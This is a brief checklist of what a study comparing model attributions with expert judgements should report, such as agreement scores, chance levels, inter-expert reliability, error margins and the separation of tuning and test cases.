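- the agreement score, the number of top inputs compared, the treatment of signs, and the level expected by chance
- agreement for correct and incorrect predictions separately, and for the random attributions and the faulty model
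- how well each expert agreed with the others and with their own earlier answers, with any corrected correlation beside the uncorrected one
- the number of judgements from each expert and each machine, and how the error margin allows for repeated judgements
- which cases the researchers used for tuning and which they kept for the final test
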